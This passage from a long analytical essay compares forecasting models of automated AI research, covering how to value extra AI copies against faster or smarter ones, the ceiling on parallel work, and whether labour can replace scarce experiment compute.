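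The company can choose group size and batch size separately, because they appear in separate factors. Whenever λ is below 1, larger groups help until communication delays cancel the gain.

For the batch size, consider a 1% increase in b. It raises b^λ by λ%. It also raises the amount of data the chips must read by a percentage equal to the caches' share of that data, bK/(W + bK). The best batch is the one at which these are equal, so that the caches account for a share λ of everything the chips read. Solving for b gives:

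b* = λW / ((1 − λ)K)

With 5 TB of weights and 25 GB of cache per copy, W/K is 200. The table shows the best batch for four values of λ and the workforce that 1,000 chips would support in groups of four.

| λ | Better of Dean's two extremes | Best batch per group | Copies | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fast, by 2.6 times | 133 | 33,000 | 346 |
| 0.5 | Fast, by 1.4 times | 200 | 50,000 | 288 |
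| 0.6 | Slow, by 1.3 times | 300 | 75,000 | 230 |
| 0.7 | Slow, by 2.4 times | 467 | 117,000 | 173 |

The disagreement about λ looks much less serious here than in the comparison of extremes. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the best number of copies by 3.5 and halves their speed. At λ = 0.5, a company that makes its batches half or twice the ideal size loses only about 6% of its research labour, compared with 57% for the batch of 10 in Dean's fast arrangement.

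Dean's main estimate for early 2027 is the best arrangement for λ = 0.6, with caches making up 60% of the data. This λ rests only on a guess about how the company would value headcount and speed, but it matches the exponent that Davidson and Houlden chose.

Later in Dean's forecast, the model shrinks but the batches stay large. By the end of 2027, caches make up 90% of what the chips read, which would be optimal only at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.6, the formula would give batches of 60 instead of 360. The company would then have 100,000 copies instead of 600,000 and get 36% more research labour. But each copy would have to write about 1,700 tokens a second, much faster than the speeds measured so far. Communication delays would probably force the company to keep more copies than the formula gives.

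Measured tradeoffs between speed and number of copies imply a break-even λ, below which extra speed is worth the lost copies. In SemiAnalysis' test on Nvidia chips, running copies ten times faster cut their number about 300-fold, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.4. At Anthropic's prices in February 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 was worthwhile only if λ was below 0.34. By November, the cheaper fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 had raised that threshold to 0.57, assuming the full 2.5-fold speedup. At that price, a company would buy speed if it accepted the AI Futures Model's λ of 0.5, but not if it accepted Davidson and Houlden's 0.6.

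### Whether the discount should apply to speed

Some models apply the parallel exponent to all research labour, including the part that comes from faster thinking. A commenter on Davidson's 2023 model objected to this, using the example of AI taking over coding so that the same researchers work twice as fast. The commenter argued that there should be no penalty, because nobody new is working in parallel. But the model raises the entire output of research to the power of 0.7, which turns the doubling into a gain of 62%.

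Davidson and Houlden's simulation has the same structure. Leaving out the constants, its equations are:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β), with R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. The parameter β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α = 0.5 is the weight given to labour relative to experiments. Because λ applies to R, labour has an exponent of λα = 0.3, regardless of the source of the extra labour.

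Forethought's separate estimate of the initial speedup from ASARA discounts extra copies more than extra speed. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, while running them 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined speedup is about 15. If λ had applied to speed as well, as it does in the simulation, the combined speedup would have been 900^0.3, or 7.7.

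The two calculations agree because Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent parallel copies. At λ = 0.6, matching a doubling of speed takes 3.2 times as many copies, because 3.2^0.6 is 2. Thirty times the speed is equivalent to 290 times the copies. In these units, ASARA supplies about 8,700 times the original research labour, compared with 900 from multiplying 30 by 30. Raising 8,700 to the power 0.3 gives 15 again.

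So the simulation treats speed correctly if the conversion gives it this much weight. That is hard to verify because Davidson and Houlden do not list speed gains separately. They mention faster thinking as one possible benefit of improvements made after a model's main training run, and they multiply their estimate of the returns to research by 1.45 to cover all such improvements.

The AI Futures Model adds human and AI labour together on each coding task, combines the tasks, and takes the square root of the total. It has no separate term for a copy's speed. Research taste multiplies the result afterwards, so the discount does not affect taste. Tadepalli also applies λ to research output as a whole.

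In models that combine the number of copies and their speed into a single total, a million copies at normal speed count the same as 1,000 copies at 1,000 times normal speed. These models leave out a company's option to avoid the discount on extra copies by running fewer copies faster. Davidson made this point to a critic who thought the penalty in the 2023 model was too small. If extra copies are worth little, then switching to fewer, much faster copies brings a very large gain, and AI would speed up research even more when it arrives. Greenblatt made a similar point about a hypothetical company whose automated workforce is 50 times larger and 50 times faster than its human one. At λ = 0.4, the extra workers are worth only about a fivefold increase in speed, while the 50-fold increase in speed counts in full.

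### A ceiling on useful headcount

However small λ is, the formula allows progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough copies. Trammell considers this implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing changes, and more engineers can't remove the wait between rounds. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at once.

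Trammell calls the tools and methods that let researchers divide and recombine their work "parallelization technology". Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents is an example. At any moment, the research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. Better tools increase how much effort can be absorbed, but developing them is itself a research problem with the same limits.

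Suppose current tools let 10,000 copies work together usefully. Under the usual formula with λ = 0.5, going from 10,000 copies to 300,000 would multiply research labour by 5.5. If 10,000 were a hard ceiling, the extra copies would add nothing. In that case, the company would do better to run 10,000 copies and spend the rest of its budget on making them faster or more capable.

Trammell's paper-length treatment, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, develops the theory. What happens after AI fully automates research depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

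- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling doesn't matter and the standard models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly than those models predict.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without causing continued acceleration.

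This weakens the usual evidence for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters ask whether AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort that went into them. If they haven't, automated research on a fixed supply of chips won't keep accelerating in Trammell's model either. But it may not keep accelerating even if they have, because there may never have been enough human researchers to reach the ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past.

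The number of researchers who can work together may have a much higher ceiling for AIs than for people. New copies can start with the same weights and background information as existing ones, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that this could bring a large one-time jump in that number. But the ceiling would still be finite, and a fast-growing population of copies could reach it.

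Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies that hire people get some variety automatically, even if each new hire is a little less able than the last. Trammell thinks the lack of variety is a severe limitation today but expects it to fade, since developers can train copies differently and let them learn from different experiences. AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

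Few people have studied how high the ceiling is for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a short, fixed time. The time limit would help separate the discount for parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell also proposes examining past improvements to the same small model. If each one works equally well without the others, separate teams could have found them all at the same time. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and extra copies would have saved little time.

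## How models convert a smarter model into equivalent extra copies

The parallel exponent compares a larger workforce with a faster one on the assumption that every copy is the same model, so it doesn't measure the value of a better model. If a company's next model does better research at the same speed, a forecaster who wants a single total for research labour has to decide how many copies of the old model each new copy counts as.

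The exchange rate, x, is how many doublings of the number of copies equal one doubling of training efficiency in value. Davidson and Houlden put x at about 2. At x = 2, halving the compute needed for training is worth as much as quadrupling the number of copies.

### Counting every gain in copies

Forethought's paper measures every software gain in equivalent copies, so x has to include all the benefits of a better training method. Davidson and Houlden add up two benefits of doubling training efficiency. First, the company can use the same chips to train a model as good as one that would have needed twice the compute under the old methods. Second, each unit of compute spent running such a model produces more useful work than before. N is the number of times output doubles.

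The new model is also cheaper to run than an equally able model built with the old methods. Developers usually spend a larger training budget by increasing the size of the model and the amount of training data in equal proportion. Twice the compute therefore makes a model larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and raises its running cost by the same factor. A better training method avoids that increase, and a saving of √2 is half a doubling:

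x = N + 0.5

The saving is relative to the old way of reaching the new ability. The new model is the same size as its predecessor, so the company can run as many copies as before. At x = 2, each new copy is worth four old ones.

The 0.5 is based on the assumption that better methods work by making models smaller. Forethought notes in an appendix that many other improvements cut the costs of training and running a model by similar amounts. For those, the second term would be closer to 1.

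### Where the value of 2 comes from

Davidson and Houlden estimate x from two kinds of evidence. Small machine-learning experiments put x at about 1.7, which means that N is 1.2 and that doubling training compute yields 2.3 times as much output per unit of running cost. Studies of human productivity put x at about 2.5, which means that N is 2 and that the same doubling quadruples output per unit of running cost. Their weighted average of 2 for x implies that they gave the experiments about five-eighths of the weight.

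The paper doesn't name the experiments or the studies. Its footnote points to Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, where the estimates of N are in *Part 3*, a set of additional appendices. When a reader asked for the studies in early 2025, Davidson linked to the same appendices. Davidson's report came out in June 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

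Neither kind of evidence measures N for AI research directly. Using results from small models means assuming they hold for far larger models doing much harder work. Human studies can show how much more a better worker produces, but estimating N from them also requires an estimate of how much training compute it would take to produce the same difference in ability between models.

The unit is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly training methods improve. They suggest that the compute needed to reach a given ability through pre-training (the main training run on large amounts of data) falls several-fold each year, but the review does not treat the specific numbers as reliable. If efficiency has improved faster than forecasters think, past gains in ability took more doublings, and each doubling added less ability.

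A simpler convention is to ignore the difference between smarter models and models that need less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines automated research effort as the efficiency of AI systems multiplied by the compute that runs them. Doubling efficiency then doubles research effort, so x = 1 if efficiency means training efficiency.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, x doubles the estimate of r, the returns to software research, which determines whether progress accelerates. It also sets the recent pace of progress in their simulation. They estimate that training efficiency, including improvements made after the main training run, doubles every six months, so software measured in copies doubles every three months.

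The paper doesn't seem to apply x to the limits of software. Its central estimate is that training efficiency could improve by another 11 OOMs after ASARA, which is about 73 doublings of software at x = 2. But a footnote converts the distance to those limits at four doublings of effective compute per year of progress, which gives 44 doublings. If the simulation follows the footnote, software reaches its limit much sooner than the paper's estimates imply.

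### What the exchange rate implies for the pace of research

A tenfold increase in training efficiency is worth 10^x times as many copies. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace of software progress rises with headcount to the power of 0.3. Ten times the effective compute therefore multiplies the pace by:

10^(0.3x)

At x = 2, this is 100^0.3, or 4.0. Davidson gave the same figure in an online discussion of the paper, saying that the median assumptions imply researchers make progress four times as fast when their effective training compute grows tenfold.

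The figure describes the immediate effect of better researchers. As software improves, further improvements become harder to find, and the simulation handles that separately.

### Do the two unrealistic assumptions cancel?

A commenter objected to measuring intelligence in copies. A researcher who could memorise and understand the entire internet might easily find ideas that nearly everyone else would miss. Any number of ordinary researchers working in parallel for a month might fail to match what that researcher did in the same time.

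Taken literally, the conversion produces absurdly large workforces. At x = 2, a gain of six orders of magnitude in training efficiency counts as a gain of 12 orders of magnitude in headcount, so 30,000 copies become equivalent to 30 quadrillion.

Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress, and defended the conversion as a way to extrapolate from small differences in ability. One can ask how many average researchers match someone slightly better than average, even if no number of them could match a genius. In Davidson's example, raising productivity by one standard deviation has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, making progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation also multiplies the speed by 1.5, six standard deviations make progress 11 times as fast.

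The simulation represents those six steps as 729 times as many copies. In reality, extra copies would increasingly get in each other's way, but the simulation assumes that tripling their number always speeds up progress by 1.5 times, however many there already are. Davidson called this assumption extremely unrealistic for literal copies, but hoped it would roughly cancel the error of treating greater intelligence as extra copies.

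Suppose one step of ability speeds up research by a factor k, and a forecaster treats that step as multiplying the number of copies by c, chosen so that c^p = k, where p is the exponent on headcount. After n steps, the simulation has c^n times as many copies and research runs (c^n)^p times as fast, which equals k^n. The choice of c therefore cancels exactly, and the simulated pace doesn't depend on how large the number of copies is.

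That works only if the forecaster chooses c and p together. Davidson and Houlden set x at 2 and varied p between 0.15 and 0.6 in their simulations. The table shows how this affects the value of a smarter model.

| Exponent on headcount, p | Gain in pace from 10 times the effective compute, at x = 2 | x needed to keep the gain at 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 times | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2 |
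| 0.6 | 16 times | 1 |

Some of this variation makes sense, because p includes the importance of labour relative to experiments, which should affect the value of better researchers as well as extra ones. But p also includes the discount for parallel work. In the simulation, a heavier discount reduces the value of both extra researchers and better ones, even though the value of a better researcher has little to do with how often ordinary researchers duplicate one another's work. Davidson's defence therefore holds at the central values but weakens as p moves away from them.

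The conversion also depends on each step of ability being worth as much as the last. Greenblatt thinks that returns to ability could fall sharply just beyond the human range, even though they show no sign of doing so within it. Davidson saw a reason that returns may instead be larger at the top, which is that the most intelligent researcher in the world can reach ideas that nobody else has had the chance to find. No one has data on researchers beyond the human range.

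### Greenblatt's labour formula

Greenblatt's early-2025 estimate kept cost, speed and quality apart:

labour gain = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (productivity per token)

The first two exponents come from setting λ = 0.7 in the earlier formula for research labour, V^λ × s^(1−λ), where V is total volume. Cheaper tokens raise V because the same budget buys more of them.

Gains in productivity per token are not discounted, because a company can benefit from better thinking without coordinating any more workers. Making each token twice as productive therefore doubles research labour. The company would need 2.7 times as many copies to double it through headcount alone.

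With productivity held constant, the formula gives the earlier result that doubling training efficiency doubles research labour. Speed rises only with the cube root of the cost reduction, because a model processes its layers one after another and the number of layers grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. The combined exponent on cost reduction is therefore 0.7 + 0.3/3, or 0.8. Greenblatt's guess of a 2.4-fold saving is about 2^1.25, so research labour rises by a factor of 2^(0.8 × 1.25), or 2.

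The result is imprecise. Greenblatt considered anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible in place of 1.25, which would put the final exponent anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Greenblatt then raised the estimate to about 1.1, because a company could direct some of its effort towards speed or quality where that would help more.

Davidson replied that this gave far too little weight to smarter models and that doubling training efficiency was worth about two doublings of parallel labour. Greenblatt accepted the point and changed the exponent from about 1 to about 2.

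But the two numbers have different units. Davidson was counting parallel copies, while Greenblatt's formula measures labour after the discount for parallel work. Multiplying by λ converts copies to Greenblatt's units. At λ = 0.7, Davidson's 2 becomes 1.4, and Greenblatt's original 1 was already equivalent to an x of 1.4. The two forecasters therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, and Greenblatt's revision went too far.

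The slip affected the next calculation, in which Greenblatt squared the annual gain in training efficiency but entered the growth of the human workforce at its discounted value of 1.6 times a year. With both in the same units, the ratio that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate falls from 1.8 to about 1.3.

### Measuring ability against human professionals

In the later essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described quality in terms of human ability. Greenblatt put the gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute at about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) or, alternatively, a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession.

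On the rank scale, going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement. A tenfold improvement on the best engineer would be the best engineer that ten Earths would produce.

The same gain in SDs improves a person's rank more the higher they start. Gaining 1.2 SDs improves it about fourfold from the median, but about 100-fold from 3 SDs above the median, where there are far fewer people.

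Greenblatt thinks the rank scale may fit better around the level of the top humans, where the SD scale probably predicts faster progress than AI has made. Beyond that level, the rank scale seems to predict progress that is too slow. Greenblatt estimates that the best Go program that could now be built with 10^25 operations would have 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than needed to beat the best human. If each OOM improves rank 20-fold, the lower end of that range corresponds to the best player from 8,000 Earths. Greenblatt expects that such a program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

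The figure of 1.2 SDs comes from several comparisons that give very different answers.

| Comparison | Improvement | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on standard exams | 0.5 to 1.9 SDs for 1 to 1.5 OOMs | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on coding and mathematics contests | About 1 SD for each new model | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero at two points in its training | About 1.9 SDs for slightly under 3 times the compute | 2 to 4 |
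| Human brain size and IQ | 0.3 SDs of IQ for each SD of brain size | 2 to 6 |

For the exams, Greenblatt converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's percentiles among human test-takers into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 gained 1.2 SDs on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SDs, and GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain per OOM is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE, so that test may understate its improvement.

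The contest results come from reasoning models, which developers train further by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guessed that the step from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. These figures cover only the reward-based stage of training, not the effective compute of a whole model, so the match with the exam results is less informative than it appears.

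Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. That would be a gain of about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt was cautious about the figure because different points in a single run are a poor substitute for separate models, each trained as well as its budget allows. If the program couldn't search through possible moves during a game, the gain might be closer to 1 SD.

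The comparison with brain size is the most speculative evidence. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold larger brain is about 20 SDs larger, which would correspond to 6 SDs of IQ. But the amount of training data grows with compute too. If ten times the training compute therefore corresponds to a brain only about three times as large, the gain is 3 SDs of IQ. Larger brains may also be associated with better health or fewer harmful mutations, which would make the effect of size look larger than it is. Greenblatt gave this evidence little weight, but it raised the estimate somewhat.

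All the evidence from language models comes from exams and contests with short, well-defined problems. The reference group is often the general population of test-takers, whereas the forecast is about professionals in a field. Greenblatt acknowledged this mismatch but thought other errors mattered more.

### After six orders of magnitude

Greenblatt's forecast starts with copies about 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) below the best humans in AI research and 1 SD below them in other research. Six orders of magnitude add 7.2 SDs, which puts the copies about 6 SDs above the best human in a typical field. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so the copies would be about 11 SDs above it. Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends at 7 to 9 SDs.

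On the rank scale, the same six OOMs improve rank by about eight OOMs. A copy that began as the tenth-best AI researcher would end up equivalent to the best researcher from ten million Earths. This result is much less extreme than the SD forecast, since even 7 SDs above the median corresponds to the best person from 400,000 Earths.

Greenblatt checked the SD result with a method that doesn't require estimating effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. If the first year after full automation brings five years of progress at that rate, the copies gain another 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from the other method.

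However, progress will probably have sped up before full automation. If AI crosses the gap in one year while progress is three times its normal rate, the crossing requires three years' worth of normal progress. Five more years' worth of progress would then add only 5 SDs.

The 20 million copies at the end of the forecast, each running at 200 times human speed, would do as much thinking as 4 billion people. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance that, without further AI progress, these copies could transform technology within a year as much as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing would.

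### Checking the exchange rate against the ability scales

Davidson tested the figure of 4 by combining Greenblatt's scale with a survey of AI researchers conducted for *AI 2027*. The survey estimated how much faster a company would make progress with better researchers, and the scale gave the effective compute needed to produce them. The calculation suggested that ten times the effective compute would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.5.

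Lifland pointed out that Davidson had used the wrong figure from the survey: 2.5, the estimated speedup if top researchers replaced the existing staff of a real company. Because a better model improves every copy at once, the right comparison was between a company made up entirely of median researchers and one made up entirely of top researchers, for which the estimate was 6.25. Davidson corrected the calculation and got 2.2. Lifland noted that this was still below 4, but that 4 would fall within a 90% range if the inputs had reasonable uncertainty.

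A footnote in Forethought's paper lets readers reconstruct both results. It assumes that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th-best in the world, three OOMs of rank below the best. At a 20-fold improvement in rank per OOM of effective compute, closing that gap takes 2.3 OOMs of effective compute. A 6.25-fold speedup over those 2.3 OOMs works out to a factor of 2.2 per OOM, and a 2.5-fold speedup to a factor of 1.5.

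With an exponent of 0.3 on headcount, a speedup of 2.2 implies an x of 1.1, little more than half the adopted value. But this calculation counts only the gain in quality. In Greenblatt's split, the same OOM also provides three times the copies and 1.25 times the speed. In Davidson and Houlden's model, those gains multiply the speedup by a further 1.39 and 1.12. The total speedup is then 3.4, which implies an x of 1.8. Davidson recognised that including these gains would narrow the gap but didn't work out by how much.

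The value of x also depends on the ability scale. In a profession of two million, the 1,000th-best person is 3.3 SDs above the median and the best is 4.9. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, closing that gap takes 1.3 OOMs, so quality alone speeds up progress by 4.0 times per OOM. Greenblatt's essay, however, puts the median employee of an AI company at 1.5 SDs and the best few at 4.5. This gap is wider, so quality speeds up progress by 2.1 times per OOM. With the extra copies and speed included, x is 2.6 on the first scale and 1.7 on the second.

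The table shows these estimates on a common scale, with an exponent of 0.3 on headcount. Dividing Greenblatt's exponents by 0.7 converts them to copies.

| Basis | x | Gain in pace from 10 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's check before the correction, quality only | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI's simpler convention | 1 | 2.0 times |
| Davidson's check after the correction, quality only | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
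| Greenblatt's original exponent of 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 times |
| Small machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| Corrected check with extra copies and speed, rank scale | 1.8 | 3.4 times |
| Davidson and Houlden's adopted value | 2 | 4.0 times |
| Human productivity studies | 2.5 | 5.6 times |
| Corrected check with extra copies and speed, SD scale | 1.7 to 2.6 | 3.2 to 6.1 times |
| Greenblatt's revised exponent of 2 | 2.9 | 7.2 times |

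The adopted value of 2 is well within the range of the estimates that count every benefit of better training methods. This is weak support, because every version of the check depends on the same survey answer. Davidson also suspected that researchers might have predicted a similar speedup from replacing the tenth-best researcher with the best. If they had, the rank scale would give an 11-fold speedup per OOM from quality alone, and an x of about 3.5.

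Davidson also noticed that the low original figure of 1.5 implied a company would gain less from doubling its effective training compute, with the same number of copies, than from doubling the number of copies. Davidson thought this seemed wrong. At 1.5, doubling effective compute speeds up progress by 13%, compared with 23% for doubling the copies. At the corrected figure of 2.2, doubling effective compute speeds up progress by 27%, slightly more than doubling the copies does. Doubling the copies would again give the larger gain if the exponent on headcount were above 0.34.

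The comparison changes if the company gets its extra effective compute by spending twice as much on training, with no improvement in methods. The larger model costs 1.4 times as much to run, so a fixed inference budget supports fewer copies. The gain at 2.2 then drops to 14%, and doubling the copies is better. At x = 2, the larger model is still better, with a gain of 37%, and the two options break even at x = 1.5.

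## Research taste as a separate multiplier when experiments are scarce

An AI company tests many of its research ideas by training mostly small models, and its chips limit how many of these trials it can run at once. Suppose it can run 100 trials a week and one in 50 leads to a useful improvement, so it finds two improvements a week. Ten times as many automated researchers could prepare each trial sooner and study the results more closely, but they could still run only 100 trials a week. Better researchers who chose ideas that worked one time in ten would find ten improvements a week with the same chips.

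The exchange rate x counts a smarter model as extra copies, which hides this difference. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a shortage of experiments therefore reduces the value of better researchers as well as extra ones. The AI Futures Model gives research taste a separate multiplier, which such a shortage does not reduce.

Extra copies can partly make up for scarce experiments by catching bugs before a trial starts or working out how to test an idea on a smaller model. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily replace the other, and complements if a company mostly needs them together. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* lists the limit on parallel experiments as one of two major obstacles to runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips, along with the time it takes to train each new model.

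### How much computing power goes to experiments

Dean expected experiments to become a bottleneck as AI took over research labour, so the forecast gives experiments a fast-growing share of the leading company's chips. The last row below shows how the company splits chips between experiments and AI research labour.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (H100 equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
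| Share for research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Share for running automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Researchers' part of the two combined | 20% | 38% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

Even so, each researcher would have less compute for experiments. In Dean's 2024 figures, a company with roughly 1,000 employees has about 10,000 H100s for experiments, or ten per employee. In early 2027, 300,000 copies would share about a million H100s, or 3.3 each. Dean estimates that those copies would think around 20 times as fast as people, so experiment compute per unit of thinking would fall about 60-fold.

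The share of compute that experiments start with is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Dean has training runs using ten times as much compute as experiments that year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Epoch AI counts training as experimental unless it directly affected a released model. But if experiments already take most of the research budget, a company can't relieve a shortage by raising their share nearly ninefold, as the company Dean describes does.

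Spending on automated researchers is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

### Two ways to combine labour and experiments

Davidson and Houlden calculate research input as L^0.5 × C^0.5, where L is labour and C is experiment compute. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Because both powers are 0.5, doubling labour raises research input by 41% however scarce experiments are, and a million times the labour raises it a thousandfold. Forethought's central estimate of the initial speedup from ASARA is a factor of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.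 The estimate draws on this formula, surveys of AI researchers, and a list of specific gains that automated researchers could make.

METR also uses a Cobb-Douglas function in its eight-parameter model, but gives labour only 12% to 35% of the total weight. The weights determine how a company should divide its chips between running researchers and running experiments. Equal weights imply an even split, and weights like METR's imply 12% to 35% for researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas, this division stays the same however good the researchers become. In Dean's forecast, the researchers' share of chips falls from 30% to 15% during 2027, which fits better with labour and experiments being complements.

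The AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements. It uses a constant-elasticity function, a more general form that includes Cobb-Douglas as a special case:

X = (w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes useful experiments. L is coding labour after the discount for parallel work, and w is its weight. E is experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, so ten times the chips multiplies E by only about 4.5. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when ρ is zero, and the model's median value for ρ is about −0.155.

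If ρ is negative, adding labour can raise throughput only up to a ceiling. If both inputs start at 1 and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and throughput approaches (1 − w)^(1/ρ). The model's developers are very unsure how high this ceiling is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

Eli Lifland, one of the developers, told METR that Cobb-Douglas was implausible because it allowed a fixed amount of labour to make infinite progress with infinite compute. METR found this less implausible than he did, since infinite compute might let developers create algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. METR also argued that using Cobb-Douglas hardly affects forecasts of when AI will automate research, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in that period.

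A calculation with equal weights partly supports this. If discounted labour grows tenfold, throughput rises 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold with ρ at −0.155. For a hundredfold increase, the figures are 10 and 6.7. But for a millionfold increase they are 1,000 and 43, so the choice between the two assumptions matters much more after full automation, a period METR's model is not meant to forecast.

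### What company data show about substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how easily labour replaces compute. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Cobb-Douglas has a σ of exactly 1, and the AI Futures Model's ρ is equivalent to a σ of 0.87.

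When research compute is measured in raw terms, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 2.58, which implies that they are strong substitutes. As compute became cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If the two had been complements, companies would have spent a growing share on labour to keep it from holding back their research.

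The second version counts experiments near the scale of the company's frontier model. Those models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their spending on compute, which suggests they had no good replacement for it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Economic theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

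| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate outside price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but with the different compute prices, the raw-compute estimate falls just below 1, where Cobb-Douglas would fit about as well as any other form.

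The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could badly distort the second version. The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

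In an online version of the study, the two economists said they would choose the frontier version if they had to pick. Cunningham and colleagues, including both economists, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

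The answer affects whether automated research on a fixed supply of chips would keep accelerating. With β as the rate at which improvements become harder to find, Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β.
- If σ equals 1, λ times labour's weight must exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible.

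A commenter objected that better software reduces the compute needed to run experiments as well as researchers. If each chip can run more experiments every year, progress can accelerate even when σ is below 1. The economists accepted this for the raw-compute version. In the frontier version, the gain lasts only if the company stops scaling up its models and runs experiments at a fixed level of capability with less and less compute, because scaling makes each experiment larger.

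The study treats all labour as equal in quality, so it measures only the effect of adding workers. Even if σ were zero, progress could still come from choosing better experiments.

### Quality inside the labour term

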